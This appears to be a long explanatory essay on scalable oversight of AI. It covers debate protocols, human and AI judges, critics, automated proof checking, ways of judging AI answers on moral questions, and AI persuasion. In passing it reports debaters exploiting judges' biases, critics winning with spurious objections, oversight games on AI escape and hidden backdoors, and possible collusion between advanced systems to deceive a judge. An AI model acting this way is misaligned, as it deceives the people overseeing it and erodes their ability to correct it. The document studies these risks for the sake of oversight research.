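| 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 500,000 |
| 5 | 31,250 |
| 10 | 977 |
| 15 | 31 |
| 20 | 1 |

After about 20 halvings, Alice and Bob agree on the number before a single step and disagree on the number after it. The judge does that step and sees who is right. If Alice's final answer is false, Bob can always win by telling the truth, as long as he can do the whole computation himself.

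*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) extends this saving to every problem in PSPACE. It proves that the number of bits of the debate a judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so each doubling of the length adds a fixed amount of reading. This result limits how much the judge must read, but not how long the judge needs to understand it, and a person may need a month of study to understand a short statement.

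The theorem about PSPACE also assumes perfect debaters. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that no computer, however superhuman, is likely to solve the hardest cases even in NP. The judge's ability to check an answer would then help little, because neither debater could find one. Irving and colleagues offer the result only as an analogy.

Irving and colleagues worry more about human judges. People may side with whichever debater repeats what they already believe. Most human reasoning also doesn't break down into steps as clear as those of a computation. They imagine a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. If the debaters agree on three statements and disagree only about whether a fourth follows, the judge might be able to check that inference without knowing what the technical words mean. It is uncertain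 whether people can do this reliably over a long debate.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In the million-step example, Bob can find the false step because he can do the computation. But in some arguments, both debaters may know there is a mistake and have no practical way to find it. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has come up in experiments as well as in theory.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate it with prime numbers. Suppose someone multiplies two secret primes of 500 digits each, and Alice falsely claims that the product is itself prime. She divides the possible smaller factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. Both debaters can learn from a quick test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't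 reveal the factors.

Under the usual rules, Bob has to choose a range to dispute. He can only guess, so he has about a 1 in 10 chance of being right. Alice then divides that range into ten smaller ones, and he has to guess again. To reach the factor, he would have to guess right about 500 times in a row. In this example the judge could run the quick test too, but many research questions have no such test.

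In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, still divides the claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then pick a probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low.

In the prime-number example, Bob knows that one of the ten claims is false but not which, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. Suppose that Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, and that the judge could settle the claim at once. In nine cases out of ten the claim is true, and she gains 0.1, the size of Bob's error. Otherwise she loses 0.9. Her average gain is

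0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

So she can't profit from a flaw that neither she nor Bob can find. To gain anything, she would have to know more than Bob about where the factor lies. In the full protocol, the debate then moves to the claim she picked, and a human judges only at the end.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, on average, an honest Bob can compete with a dishonest Alice without vastly more computing power. The guarantee is practical only if Alice divides each claim into only a few parts, because the bound on Bob's work includes a factor of 2^(3*q), where *q* is the number of parts. This factor is 64 for two parts but about a billion for ten.

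An honest Alice can also win under two assumptions. First, there must be a way to divide the problem into smaller questions, all of which she can answer correctly. Second, the argument must be stable, which means small errors about the parts can't have a large effect on the conclusion. If each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong, where ρ (rho) is a modest number.

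Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and someone claims that most studies support it. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the claim has at most a 4% chance of being wrong. In an argument with 100 steps that all have to hold, ρ is 100. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, the upper bound on the argument's chance of failing is 100%, which gives no assurance.

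Repeatedly dividing such an argument in two doesn't avoid the problem. In the million-step computation, every step matters, so ρ is 2 at each of the 20 divisions. The theorem then guarantees an honest Alice a reward of only 1/2²¹, about one two-millionth of the most she can win in a round. The method therefore suits questions with a lot of overlapping evidence better than long chains of reasoning, for which a formal proof would be more useful.

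When no stable division exists, Alice loses even if she is right. This is safer than accepting false claims, but people would have to do without some true ones. An earlier version of the proof defined stability wrongly, which made the main theorem false as stated. Three of the paper's authors found and fixed the error.

### How well people judge debates

Early experiments with debate gave mixed results. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between strong models helped weaker judges when only the debaters could read the text under discussion, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). When Kenton and colleagues tested debaters without that advantage the same year, debate did not consistently do better than asking the judge directly.

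Two later studies tested people on factual claims they might already have views about. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half of whom were sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19. In some sessions, participants judged claims from a set of 121 after three rounds of debate between two copies of GPT-4o. In others, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for one answer, which was right about half the time.

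Carro and colleagues ran a study with 507 people on ten little-known topics in science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with 100 words a turn. About half the judges started with a false belief about the topic.

| Experiment | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
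| Rahman and colleagues, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate and a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

In both studies, debate helped but a single adviser didn't. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, about half the judges who started with the right answer changed their minds when a single adviser argued for a false one. This matters because most people who consult a chatbot hear from only one adviser.

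Among people with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15.2 percentage points higher with debate than with a single adviser. Among sceptics it was only 4.7 points higher, which could easily be chance.

Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. An accuracy of 58% or even 70% is far too low to accept a new drug or theorem on the judge's word. People could instead act only on confident judgments. When Carro and colleagues kept only judgments with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy was 75%, but only slightly more than a quarter of the judgments remained.

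A debater can also exploit judges' cognitive biases. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports on debates in which one side used a known bias. Of the 188 judges who did not base their decision on inconsistencies in the arguments, 119 (63%) chose that side. Of the eight who did, only two chose it. Eight people are too few to show that looking for inconsistencies protects a judge, but training judges to do so would be easy to test. The few judges who mentioned the bias sided with the debater who used it about as often as the rest, so noticing it was not enough by itself.

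### AI judges and wider gaps in ability

If people had to judge every debate, their time would limit how many debates could be held, so developers would like weaker, trusted AI models to judge most of them. Carro and colleagues found that debate made some AI judges more accurate and others less. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which may have been chance, but the small open model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which was too large a drop to be chance. Rahman and colleagues had better results with AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs. These judges were 78.5% accurate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. A developer would therefore have to test each AI judge on the kind of question it will be used for.

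Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens as the overseen system becomes more capable than its overseer. They had AI models of different strengths play four games against one another and rated them with Elo scores, as in chess. A player rated 400 points below its opponent at a game should win about one time in eleven.

A developer could also use a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Smaller gaps make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. Engels and colleagues calculated the chance of success with the best number of steps, for a gap of 400 points in general ability:

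| Game | Overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy through discussion | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a harmful feature hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

The chances fall further as the gap widens. Debate did best partly because stronger debaters were barely better at misleading the judge, while stronger judges were better at finding the truth. These percentages come from curves fitted to the game results, so nobody has observed such a chain succeed at these rates. The debaters also always argued against each other, whereas two advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

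### Critics

In a simpler arrangement than a full debate, one AI system (the author) produces an answer and another (the critic) looks for mistakes in it. Kenton and colleagues trained a model in both roles. The critic received a higher reward when the judge rejected the answer, and the author received a higher reward when the judge accepted it. The author's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded answers that were actually correct, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between those two baselines.

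Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, whereas it fell without a critic. That may matter more than the two extra points, because when nobody knows the right answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

But critics can mislead judges too. In Kenton and colleagues' early runs, the judge favoured length, so critics wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every time. The researchers solved this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, which also left less room to explain a subtle mistake. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the answers improved but the critics learned to win with spurious objections.

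When an AI critic points to a specific passage, a person can check the complaint without rereading everything. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports a test of an AI critic on 60 published papers about AI. Experts confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes the critic flagged, or 83%, and classed 86 of them as substantive. The other 53 complaints took up some of the experts' time but did no other harm. The test can't show how many mistakes the critic missed.

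### Smaller tasks and readable answers

People can also divide a task into parts small enough to judge. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes two such proposals. In factored cognition, a person breaks a difficult task into subtasks that each take a manageable amount of time. Iterated amplification automates a person's basic judgment, then builds it up with AI help so that each round can handle harder questions than the last.

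Dividing a task makes each check easier but requires more checks, and small error rates add up, as they do when proofs rely on one another. Someone also has to check how the parts fit together, because two lemmas can each be correct but use the same word for different things.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes using disagreements between AI systems to decide what to check. The systems work together to reduce a complex dispute to simpler points that a weak judge can check. This is easier for the judge than weighing two persuasive speeches. However, if the systems share a false belief, they won't disagree about it, so the judge won't be asked to check it.

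A developer could also train AI to write solutions that are easier to check, perhaps by rewarding a correct solution only if a weaker model can also verify it. Developers can't expect readable work by default, because in Wen and colleagues' experiment, rewarding AI for passing simple tests made its programs harder to follow. Clear prose is also the wrong target. On the passage questions, training made the arguments for wrong answers more consistent, and people believed them more often. A readable solution needs to make mistakes easier to see, for example by stating each assumption and dividing the work into parts that a reader can test separately.

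Brown-Cohen and colleagues discuss an earlier form of debate that avoids unfindable flaws by making debaters write out the whole argument in a form people can judge. But for a large program, the author would have to document how and why every piece works. A system might also have to give up answers that it can find but can't explain. Irving and colleagues think people may not want such answers anyway, because these answers would be less trustworthy and could be dangerous to use.

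### OSVerify and the eleven preprints

Experts who receive far more AI-written proofs than they can read need a filter that saves them time without losing many discoveries. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) first limit the share of correct solutions that the filter may reject, for example to 5%, and then try to reject as many wrong ones as possible.

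Their system, OSVerify, splits checking into two roles. A proposer reads the whole solution, divides it into pieces and lists possible errors in each. A validator then judges each proposed error several times and classifies it as not real, minor or substantial. OSVerify rejects the solution if the validator is confident enough that at least one error is substantial.

OSVerify relies on the idea that confirming a mistake is easier than finding one. On proofs from research mathematics, the same model scored 0.68 when judging whole solutions and 0.90 when judging specific proposed errors, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On those proofs, OSVerify rejected 58.0% of the wrong solutions while staying within the 5% limit. Asking the model to judge the whole solution 16 times and counting the votes rejected 35.9%.

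To see what this saves, suppose AI produces 1,000 solutions, of which only 20 are right. Both filters keep 19 of the right ones.

| Filter | Wrong solutions left | Solutions for experts to read | Read for each right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 980 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Voting | about 628 | about 647 | 34 |
| OSVerify | about 412 | about 431 | 23 |

Experts would read about a third fewer papers, but more than 95% of those that reached them would still be wrong. The real reduction could be smaller, because Nie and colleagues chose the cut-off for rejection using the same solutions on which they measured the result. The test had only 35 correct solutions, so the 5% limit on false rejections allowed only one.

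The most striking result came from 11 preprints in which OpenAI claimed to solve major problems. OSVerify found mathematical mistakes in all of them that OpenAI's own models had overlooked, and experts confirmed the mistakes. The main conclusions survived correction, so the mistakes were more like the gaps in the human proofs of the classification of finite simple groups than like the sign error that led OpenAI to withdraw three papers. The mistakes still matter to anyone who wants to reuse a step from one of OpenAI's proofs.

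### How independent is one AI checker of another?

According to Liu, also one of OSVerify's developers, the system used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to check OpenAI's preprints. So a checker can be useful even when it comes from the same company as the author. But any error that all the models involved would miss will remain.

Liu describes two cases in which repeated AI reviews missed errors in mathematical proofs. In the first, GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof and another AI system reviewed it, but OSVerify found a major error. After GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, three more AI reviews found nothing wrong, and OSVerify then found another error that invalidated it. The second case concerned the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. Twelve rounds of review with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in an early draft of a proof.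 OSVerify found one using an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

If twelve independent reviews each had just a 30% chance of catching that error, they would all miss it only about 1.4% of the time. Either the error was very hard for every reviewer to find, or the reviews tended to miss the same kinds of error. An older model found it, so how a checker searches may matter as much as which model it uses. But OSVerify's developers chose these examples, and Liu also co-wrote the Manin paper. A fair comparison would also count the errors that other reviewers found and OSVerify missed.

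Carro and colleagues provide more systematic evidence that mixing models helps. They put AI judges on panels, gave some of them false beliefs, and let them discuss each debate. When the panel was seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be chance. When the judges came from five different models and were given different backgrounds, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. On the panels of identical judges, a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one, while on the mixed panels the reverse was true. It isn't clear how much of the gain came from mixing models and how much from the different backgrounds.

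Agreement between two checkers can also make people underestimate how many errors remain. Suppose one checker finds 20 errors in a set of papers and another finds 15, ten of which are the same. The second checker found half of the errors that the first one found, so if it found half of all the errors, there are about 30. Together they found 25, which leaves about five. That estimate is only right if the checkers are independent. If both are good at spotting algebra mistakes and bad at noticing missing assumptions, their findings will overlap a lot, and far more than five errors could remain.

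Researchers can test for this by planting errors of many kinds and recording which ones each checker misses. People should write some of these errors, since an AI system might not think of the kinds it tends to overlook. A second checker adds little unless it catches planted errors that the first one misses.

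## Judging AI answers on ethics and philosophy

Researchers can plant errors in a proof or a program because they know what a correct one looks like. They disagree about which answers to a contested moral question are wrong, so they can't do the same there. Experiments can't settle such a question, and even if someone offered a proof, people would still disagree about its premises.

A medical ethicist trained an early program called MedEthEx on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. In each case, she scored how strongly four moral duties applied to each possible response and said which response was right. The program then looked for a rule that explained all her judgments. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that MedEthEx needed one definite answer for each case, so it couldn't learn from two trainers who disagreed. Medical ethicists disagree about cases,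 principles and whole frameworks. Developers could check whether the program's answers matched its trainer's, but not whether the trainer was right. *Limitations of Computational Morality* (2026) adds that plans for artificial moral experts assume that moral expertise is possible and that machines can have it, and neither point is settled.

There are three main proposals for judging AI's answers anyway. They are easiest to compare on a single question, such as how to value future people. Suppose a government can bring about one of two futures:

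| Future | People | Well-being of each | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller population | 10 billion | 90 | 900 billion | 90 |
| Larger population | 20 billion | 50 | 1,000 billion | 50 |

The larger population is better on the total view, which adds up everyone's well-being, while the smaller one is better on the average view. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. People who never exist lose nothing, so the extra ten billion lives are no reason to choose the larger population.

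All three views have awkward consequences. The total view ranks a future with two trillion people at a well-being of 1 each, whose lives are barely worth living, above both futures in the table. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Under the average view, adding miserable people can be an improvement if they are less miserable than everyone else. Under the person-affecting view, it is hard to explain what is wrong with leaving a ruined planet to people who would never have been born under a better policy.

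### A ladder of graders

Bentham's Bulldog, whose case for AI philosophy came up earlier, proposes an "escalating ladder":

1. Human philosophers design tests and grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning.
2. Developers modify the systems to earn better grades, until they reason somewhat better than most philosophers.
3. Those systems grade the next generation, which grades the one after it, and so on.

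The graders are supposed to ignore whether they agree with a conclusion, unless it is so wrong that the reasoning must be badly flawed.

The plan assumes that people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. This is plausible up to a point, since many philosophers can see that Parfit's work is very good but few could have written it. But they had decades to judge it, and they heard objections from people nearly as able as Parfit. A grader looking at work far above human level would have neither advantage. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the gap between recognising and producing good philosophy might close at some level, but would be surprised if it closed abruptly.

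Small errors could also add up. If each generation had a 90% chance of picking the better reasoner, the chance of ten correct picks in a row would be about 35%. One wrong pick might not matter much, because a later grader could correct it, but a bias shared by all the graders is more dangerous. If every grader slightly favours confident writing, ten rounds of selection could produce extremely confident systems that reason no better than before.

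Fin Moorhouse, interviewing Bentham's Bulldog for Forethought, doubted that repeated self-evaluation would work as well as it needs to. They also discussed whether graders might reject answers that merely seem weird to people, and so lock in something mediocre. Jeremy Bentham wrote a defence of decriminalising homosexuality around 1785 but never published it. Most graders of the time would probably have failed an AI system that made the same argument.

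One system might write a superb essay on future people defending the total view, and another an equally good one defending a person-affecting view. Graders could check whether each essay addressed the awkward consequences of its view without playing them down. If both essays got top marks, the government couldn't use the marks to decide which future to choose. Graders who privately found the Repugnant Conclusion absurd might mark down the first essay, but they would then be grading its conclusion rather than its reasoning.

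### Testing methods where the answers are known

According to Bentham's Bulldog, arguably the most promising plan comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent systems with different "epistemic constitutions", or rules for forming beliefs. One system might trust intuitions about particular cases, while another might prefer simple general principles. The systems could also differ in how they weigh simplicity against fitting the data, or in how they extend lessons from science to questions outside it.

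Developers would then test the systems on mathematics, physical science and forecasting, where people can find out which answers were right. The systems with the best records would answer the open philosophical questions. This avoids asking people to grade philosophy they can't follow.

It relies on good methods carrying over from one kind of question to the other. Some probably do, since a system that ignores counterevidence when forecasting elections is unlikely to be careful in ethics. But a test can only measure the parts of a constitution that affect the answers being tested. Suppose two systems forecast equally well and differ only in how much weight they give to the intuition that the Repugnant Conclusion is repugnant. No forecast depends on that weight, so more forecasts wouldn't distinguish them.

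Even if the systems did perform differently, it might be unclear what to infer. A system that strongly prefers simple theories might do best in physics and also favour the total view, which only requires adding up wellbeing. Simplicity is a good guide in physics because simple laws have turned out to describe nature well, but there is no comparable record of success for simple moral theories.

The plan could help in a more limited way by removing known biases. Bentham's Bulldog notes that people neglect the scale of a problem when they can't picture it, so two trillion barely happy people may feel much like two billion. If a system with an excellent record on questions involving large numbers still rejected the Repugnant Conclusion, scale neglect would be a less convincing explanation of why people reject it. If the system accepted the conclusion, people would have some reason to distrust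 their own rejection of it, though they could still be right for other reasons.

### When different systems agree

A third approach is to build systems in different ways and trust what they agree on. Bentham's Bulldog suggests combining this with the ladder, and also comparing the answers from different methods. If the systems are finding the truth, their answers should converge.

How strongly agreement among AI systems supports an answer depends on how independent and how reliable the systems are. Suppose five systems answer a yes-or-no question, and people thought both answers equally likely beforehand.

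| Situation | Chance that a unanimous answer is right |
|---|---|
| Each system is right 60% of the time, independently | 88% |
| Each is right 60% of the time, but half the time all five copy a common source | 62% |
| Each is right 60% of the time, and all five always copy a common source | 60% |
| Each is right 40% of the time, independently | 12% |

Copying a common source even half the time removes nearly all the benefit of having five systems. The last row is worse, because when every system starts with misleading intuitions, unanimity is evidence *against* the answer. People can measure a system's accuracy in forecasting, but they don't know which row applies to ethical questions.

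Existing AI systems learn from much of the same writing, so agreement between them could reflect only that overlap. An article from the British Psychological Society suggests that systems trained mainly on Western literature and media are likely to give generally accepted moral answers, which people may find more persuasive for that reason.

If five systems all favoured the total view of future people, developers could look for a common source by training another system without any writing on population ethics. If it agreed too, that would be stronger evidence than agreement from a sixth similar system. Agreement about what to do may also be more useful than agreement about theory. The total view and a person-affecting view both favour preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone alive today, so a government could act on that advice without knowing which view is right. But such agreement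 can't help the government choose between the two populations in the table, where the two views conflict.

### Well-meaning AI and illegible problems

Wei Dai worries about what happens if people rely on AI before such methods work, even if the AI sincerely tries to help. A person might spend several months asking an AI adviser ethical questions about future people and find each argument convincing. They could end up with values they would have rejected if they had reflected better, even though the adviser never lied. Advisers might also lead different people to different conclusions. Dai has asked what answers Elon Musk gets about philosophy from Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's own company.

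Dai thinks some such risks probably can't be reduced to an acceptable level without pausing AI development for decades. He also lists the problem of how to treat AI systems that might be conscious, which may depend on understanding consciousness, and the concentration of power, which the economics of advanced AI may favour.

Some of these risks are what he calls illegible problems. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Dai, 2025) defines a problem as legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and so are unlikely to release an AI system before it is solved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so they may release the system without solving it.

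Dai concludes from this that work on legible problems could do harm. Suppose a company will release a system once it has fixed three problems that its executives understand, and nobody in charge has noticed a fourth. If researchers fix the three in one year instead of five, the company releases the system four years earlier, leaving four fewer years to solve the fourth. Dai also concludes that making the fourth problem legible would be almost as good as solving it.

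A commenter on the post objected that leaders don't reliably stop for problems they understand, citing the Pentagon, which gave Grok's maker a $200 million contract only days after the chatbot's "MechaHitler" scandal. If leaders would release a system regardless, fixing its known faults makes the release safer but no earlier. Dai himself describes a reply based on the views of Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback: people may have to solve some legible problems first to learn how to solve the less legible ones.

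The same commenter suspected that many neglected problems are neglected for good reason. An important problem that few people can recognise looks to everyone else much like an unimportant one. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (Dai, 2025) discusses the hope that future AI advisers will understand such problems even if people don't. But Dai notes that many of the problems are philosophical, so the advisers would need to be good at philosophy.

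### MacAskill's reply

MacAskill, who co-wrote the forecast of a century's progress in a decade, also favours slowing the fastest period of AI progress and supports a pause at about human level. But he thinks even a short delay would be valuable. He argues that stretching the fastest period from six months to a year would probably do at least as much good as stretching it from ten years to twenty, and would be much easier to achieve. His reasons are that researchers usually make the easiest progress first, and that a little extra time would keep people from being taken by surprise.

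He also thinks much can be done without a slowdown. Developers could train AI specifically for these problems, so that it can help months earlier. Governments could make sure important decision-makers hear the results, and people could try to prevent partisan AI advisers from reinforcing what their users already believe.

Dai replied that a good future may require solving several problems, all of them correctly. He illustrated this with a formula for the chance of solving one problem after *x* years:

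f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10)

The chance of solving one problem, f(x), is 50% with no extra time, and the chance of failure halves with each extra decade. If four such problems are independent, the chance of solving them all is f(x)⁴.

| Extra years | One problem solved | All four solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6% |
| 10 | 75% | 32% |
| 20 | 88% | 59% |
| 30 | 94% | 77% |

The second decade adds half as much as the first when there is one problem, but slightly more than the first when there are four. Going from six months to a year adds about one percentage point, while going from ten years to twenty adds 27.

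The numbers are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that the chance of failure takes a decade to halve. If AI help could halve it every year, two years would achieve what takes twenty in the table, and the case for MacAskill's short delay would be much stronger. So the disagreement is partly about how much trustworthy philosophical work AI could do in a few months. Dai doubts that people could tell whether the work was trustworthy, because human judgment is their only measure of progress on these questions, and AI systems may be able to exploit it more easily than they can make real progress.

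Another participant in the discussion made a stronger case for relying on AI. If AI systems matched the best human philosophers on familiar questions, there would be no special reason to expect them to do worse than people on unfamiliar ones. Otherwise, the decisions would fall to politicians and executives, most of whom are not among the best philosophers. The comparison is fair, but a bad president eventually leaves office, while a mistake shared by millions of copies of one system could affect nearly every decision at once.

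In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for giving such systems most high-stakes decisions once they are "aligned, coherent, and well-tested". However, nobody yet knows how to test AIs on moral questions.

### How far people follow AI's moral advice

All these proposals need people to judge arguments without deferring to whoever makes them. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, had a representative sample of 299 American adults rate moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4 without knowing which were which. Dolan (2024) reports in *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds* that participants tended to find the AI's answers more virtuous and trustworthy. These ratings, like those in the earlier comparison with a newspaper ethicist, measure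 only how good the advice sounds.

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested whether moral advice from AI changes people's minds. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds a buyer who will pay $300. GPT-4o wrote short arguments for keeping the promise and for taking the higher offer. The researchers told some of the 189 participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a man with a PhD in philosophy.

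Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable, but putting his name on the advice did not detectably change their judgments. Across six dilemmas, people who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish on a 100-point scale than people who read altruistic advice.

In a second experiment, 490 people first got to know an AI adviser, which the researchers had instructed to give some of them useless advice. When one person complained about lazy teammates, for example, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. The participants who got useless advice rated the adviser very poorly. Yet when it later gave them a sensible-looking argument about a moral dilemma, their views shifted as much as those of people who had seen only good advice. The average change was 18.5 points.

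In the third experiment, a recommendation with good reasons was no more persuasive than one with no reasons, though absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. This counts against the explanation that people ignored the adviser's record because they were weighing its reasons. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge advice one answer at a time and defer to it if it seems good enough.

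*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found a similar pattern, but in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), unexplained AI recommendations had less effect than those with reasoning, which influenced people about as much as social pressure from other people did. Some participants who saw the reasoning said the AI was intellectually superior and free of emotional bias, so the reasoning may have worked partly by making the AI look impressive.

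### More claims, more persuasion

The largest experiments on AI persuasion concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Averaged across conditions, the conversations moved opinions by 9.4 percentage points compared with a control group. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

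Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked better than telling it to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values, and each additional checkable claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the instruction to use facts also made models less accurate:

| Model | Accurate claims when told to use facts | Accurate claims with other instructions |
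|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

In the conditions that persuaded people most, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which six or seven (30%) were inaccurate. An average conversation had about one inaccurate claim. People don't seem to have been persuaded because the claims were false. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. The inaccuracy more likely arises because models run short of good evidence when they try to make so many claims.

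*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared newer models with skilled people in experiments with 6,923 participants. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters included four world champions, had helped choose the issues and had prepared for hours. The AI's messages averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters'. When the researchers limited the AI to a person's message length and writing speed, its advantage over debaters who had practised against it disappeared.

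Participants were very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up. Among participants contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which could be chance. A single conversation may therefore do little lasting harm, but the effect has no time to fade if someone consults the same adviser every day.

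Political claims are easier to check than moral premises, so these figures may not carry over to philosophy. They still suggest limiting the length of philosophical arguments that people grade. A grader who reads a hundred considerations in favour of the total view may be responding to the number of them. Ten would at least leave time to think about each one, though somebody would still have to check them for accuracy.

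### The long reflection

If nobody can yet tell which moral answers are right, people could put off the decisions that depend on them. The philosopher Toby Ord proposes this in *The Precipice* (2020). Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophes that could destroy its future, then "take our time to reflect upon what we truly desire" (quoted in *For A Deep Reflection*) before doing anything it can't undo. Ord calls this period the Long Reflection, and some descriptions suggest it could last tens of thousands of years. MacAskill has also promoted the idea.

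A long reflection would delay choices such as which values should govern the settlement of other star systems, because the first settlers might decide that for everyone who came later. Medicine and ordinary politics could continue. People would also hold off on filling a galaxy with barely happy lives until they had thought much harder about the total view.

AI advisers could work out the consequences of each moral view, keep track of unanswered objections, and argue for positions that have gone out of fashion. They could also warn people when opinion is shifting because of a persuasive campaign rather than a new argument, if people could trust them to tell the two apart.

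They might also make the reflection much shorter. Suppose it would take people 10,000 years unaided, but AI could do 99% of the work a hundred times faster, with people doing the other 1% at their own pace. The reflection would take about 200 years by the bottleneck formula. Even if the AI's part took no time, people would still need 100 years to read, argue and find out what it is like to live by the answers.

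*Reflecting on the Long Reflection* examines whether humanity could reach a long reflection, sustain it, and find the best future through it. Keeping it stable for so long would be a serious difficulty. With a 1% chance of collapse each century, it would have only a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years, but a 98% chance of lasting 200. Fast and trustworthy AI advisers would therefore help a great deal by shortening the reflection.

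Enforcing the reflection is harder, because one country, company or religious group could end it for everyone by launching its own settlers. Preventing that might take a world authority powerful enough to stop any such group, and that authority might impose its own values or refuse to give up power when the reflection ended. The economist Robin Hanson called the whole proposal a "crazy bad idea" in a 2021 post listed in *Long reflection*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki.

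Waiting also loses value, and the loss grows with the length of the delay, as in Bostrom's rule for valuing discoveries. If settling other star systems would bring trillions of good lives, a delay of 10,000 years could be an enormous loss on the total view but almost no loss on a person-affecting view, since the people in question don't exist yet. So people would need a partial answer to the question about future people before they could decide how long to think about it.

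Ord has the reflection begin only once humanity is safe, which leaves out questions that developers have to answer before then, such as what values to give AI systems. The wiki entry reports a related objection, that it may not make sense to divide humanity's strategy into two stages.

Some proposals are less demanding than a worldwide agreement to wait. In 80,000 Hours' *Joe Carlsmith on navigating serious philosophical confusion*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests putting future generations in a better position to answer ethical and philosophical questions, since they may have more time and be smarter and better informed. That requires keeping options open. Forethought's interview with Dai also covered whether people need to agree on philosophy for the future to go well, or whether good institutions would be enough.

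The commenter who doubted that leaders would stop for known problems offered a more concrete scheme for settling philosophical questions after advanced AI exists. It would set up 20 separate groups of philosophers, later choose one at random, and act on its conclusions only after 30 years. No group would know in advance that its answer would count, so people would have less reason to lobby or bribe any one group. The other 19 answers would show how much the result depended on which group was chosen, and the delay would give critics time to find a mistake. The groups would be independent only if they didn't all consult the same AI adviser.

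## Keeping human understanding of what AI discovers

If people could check every AI result perfectly, they would know a great deal that nobody could explain. Whether that would be enough depends on what they want science for.

### An oracle that is always right

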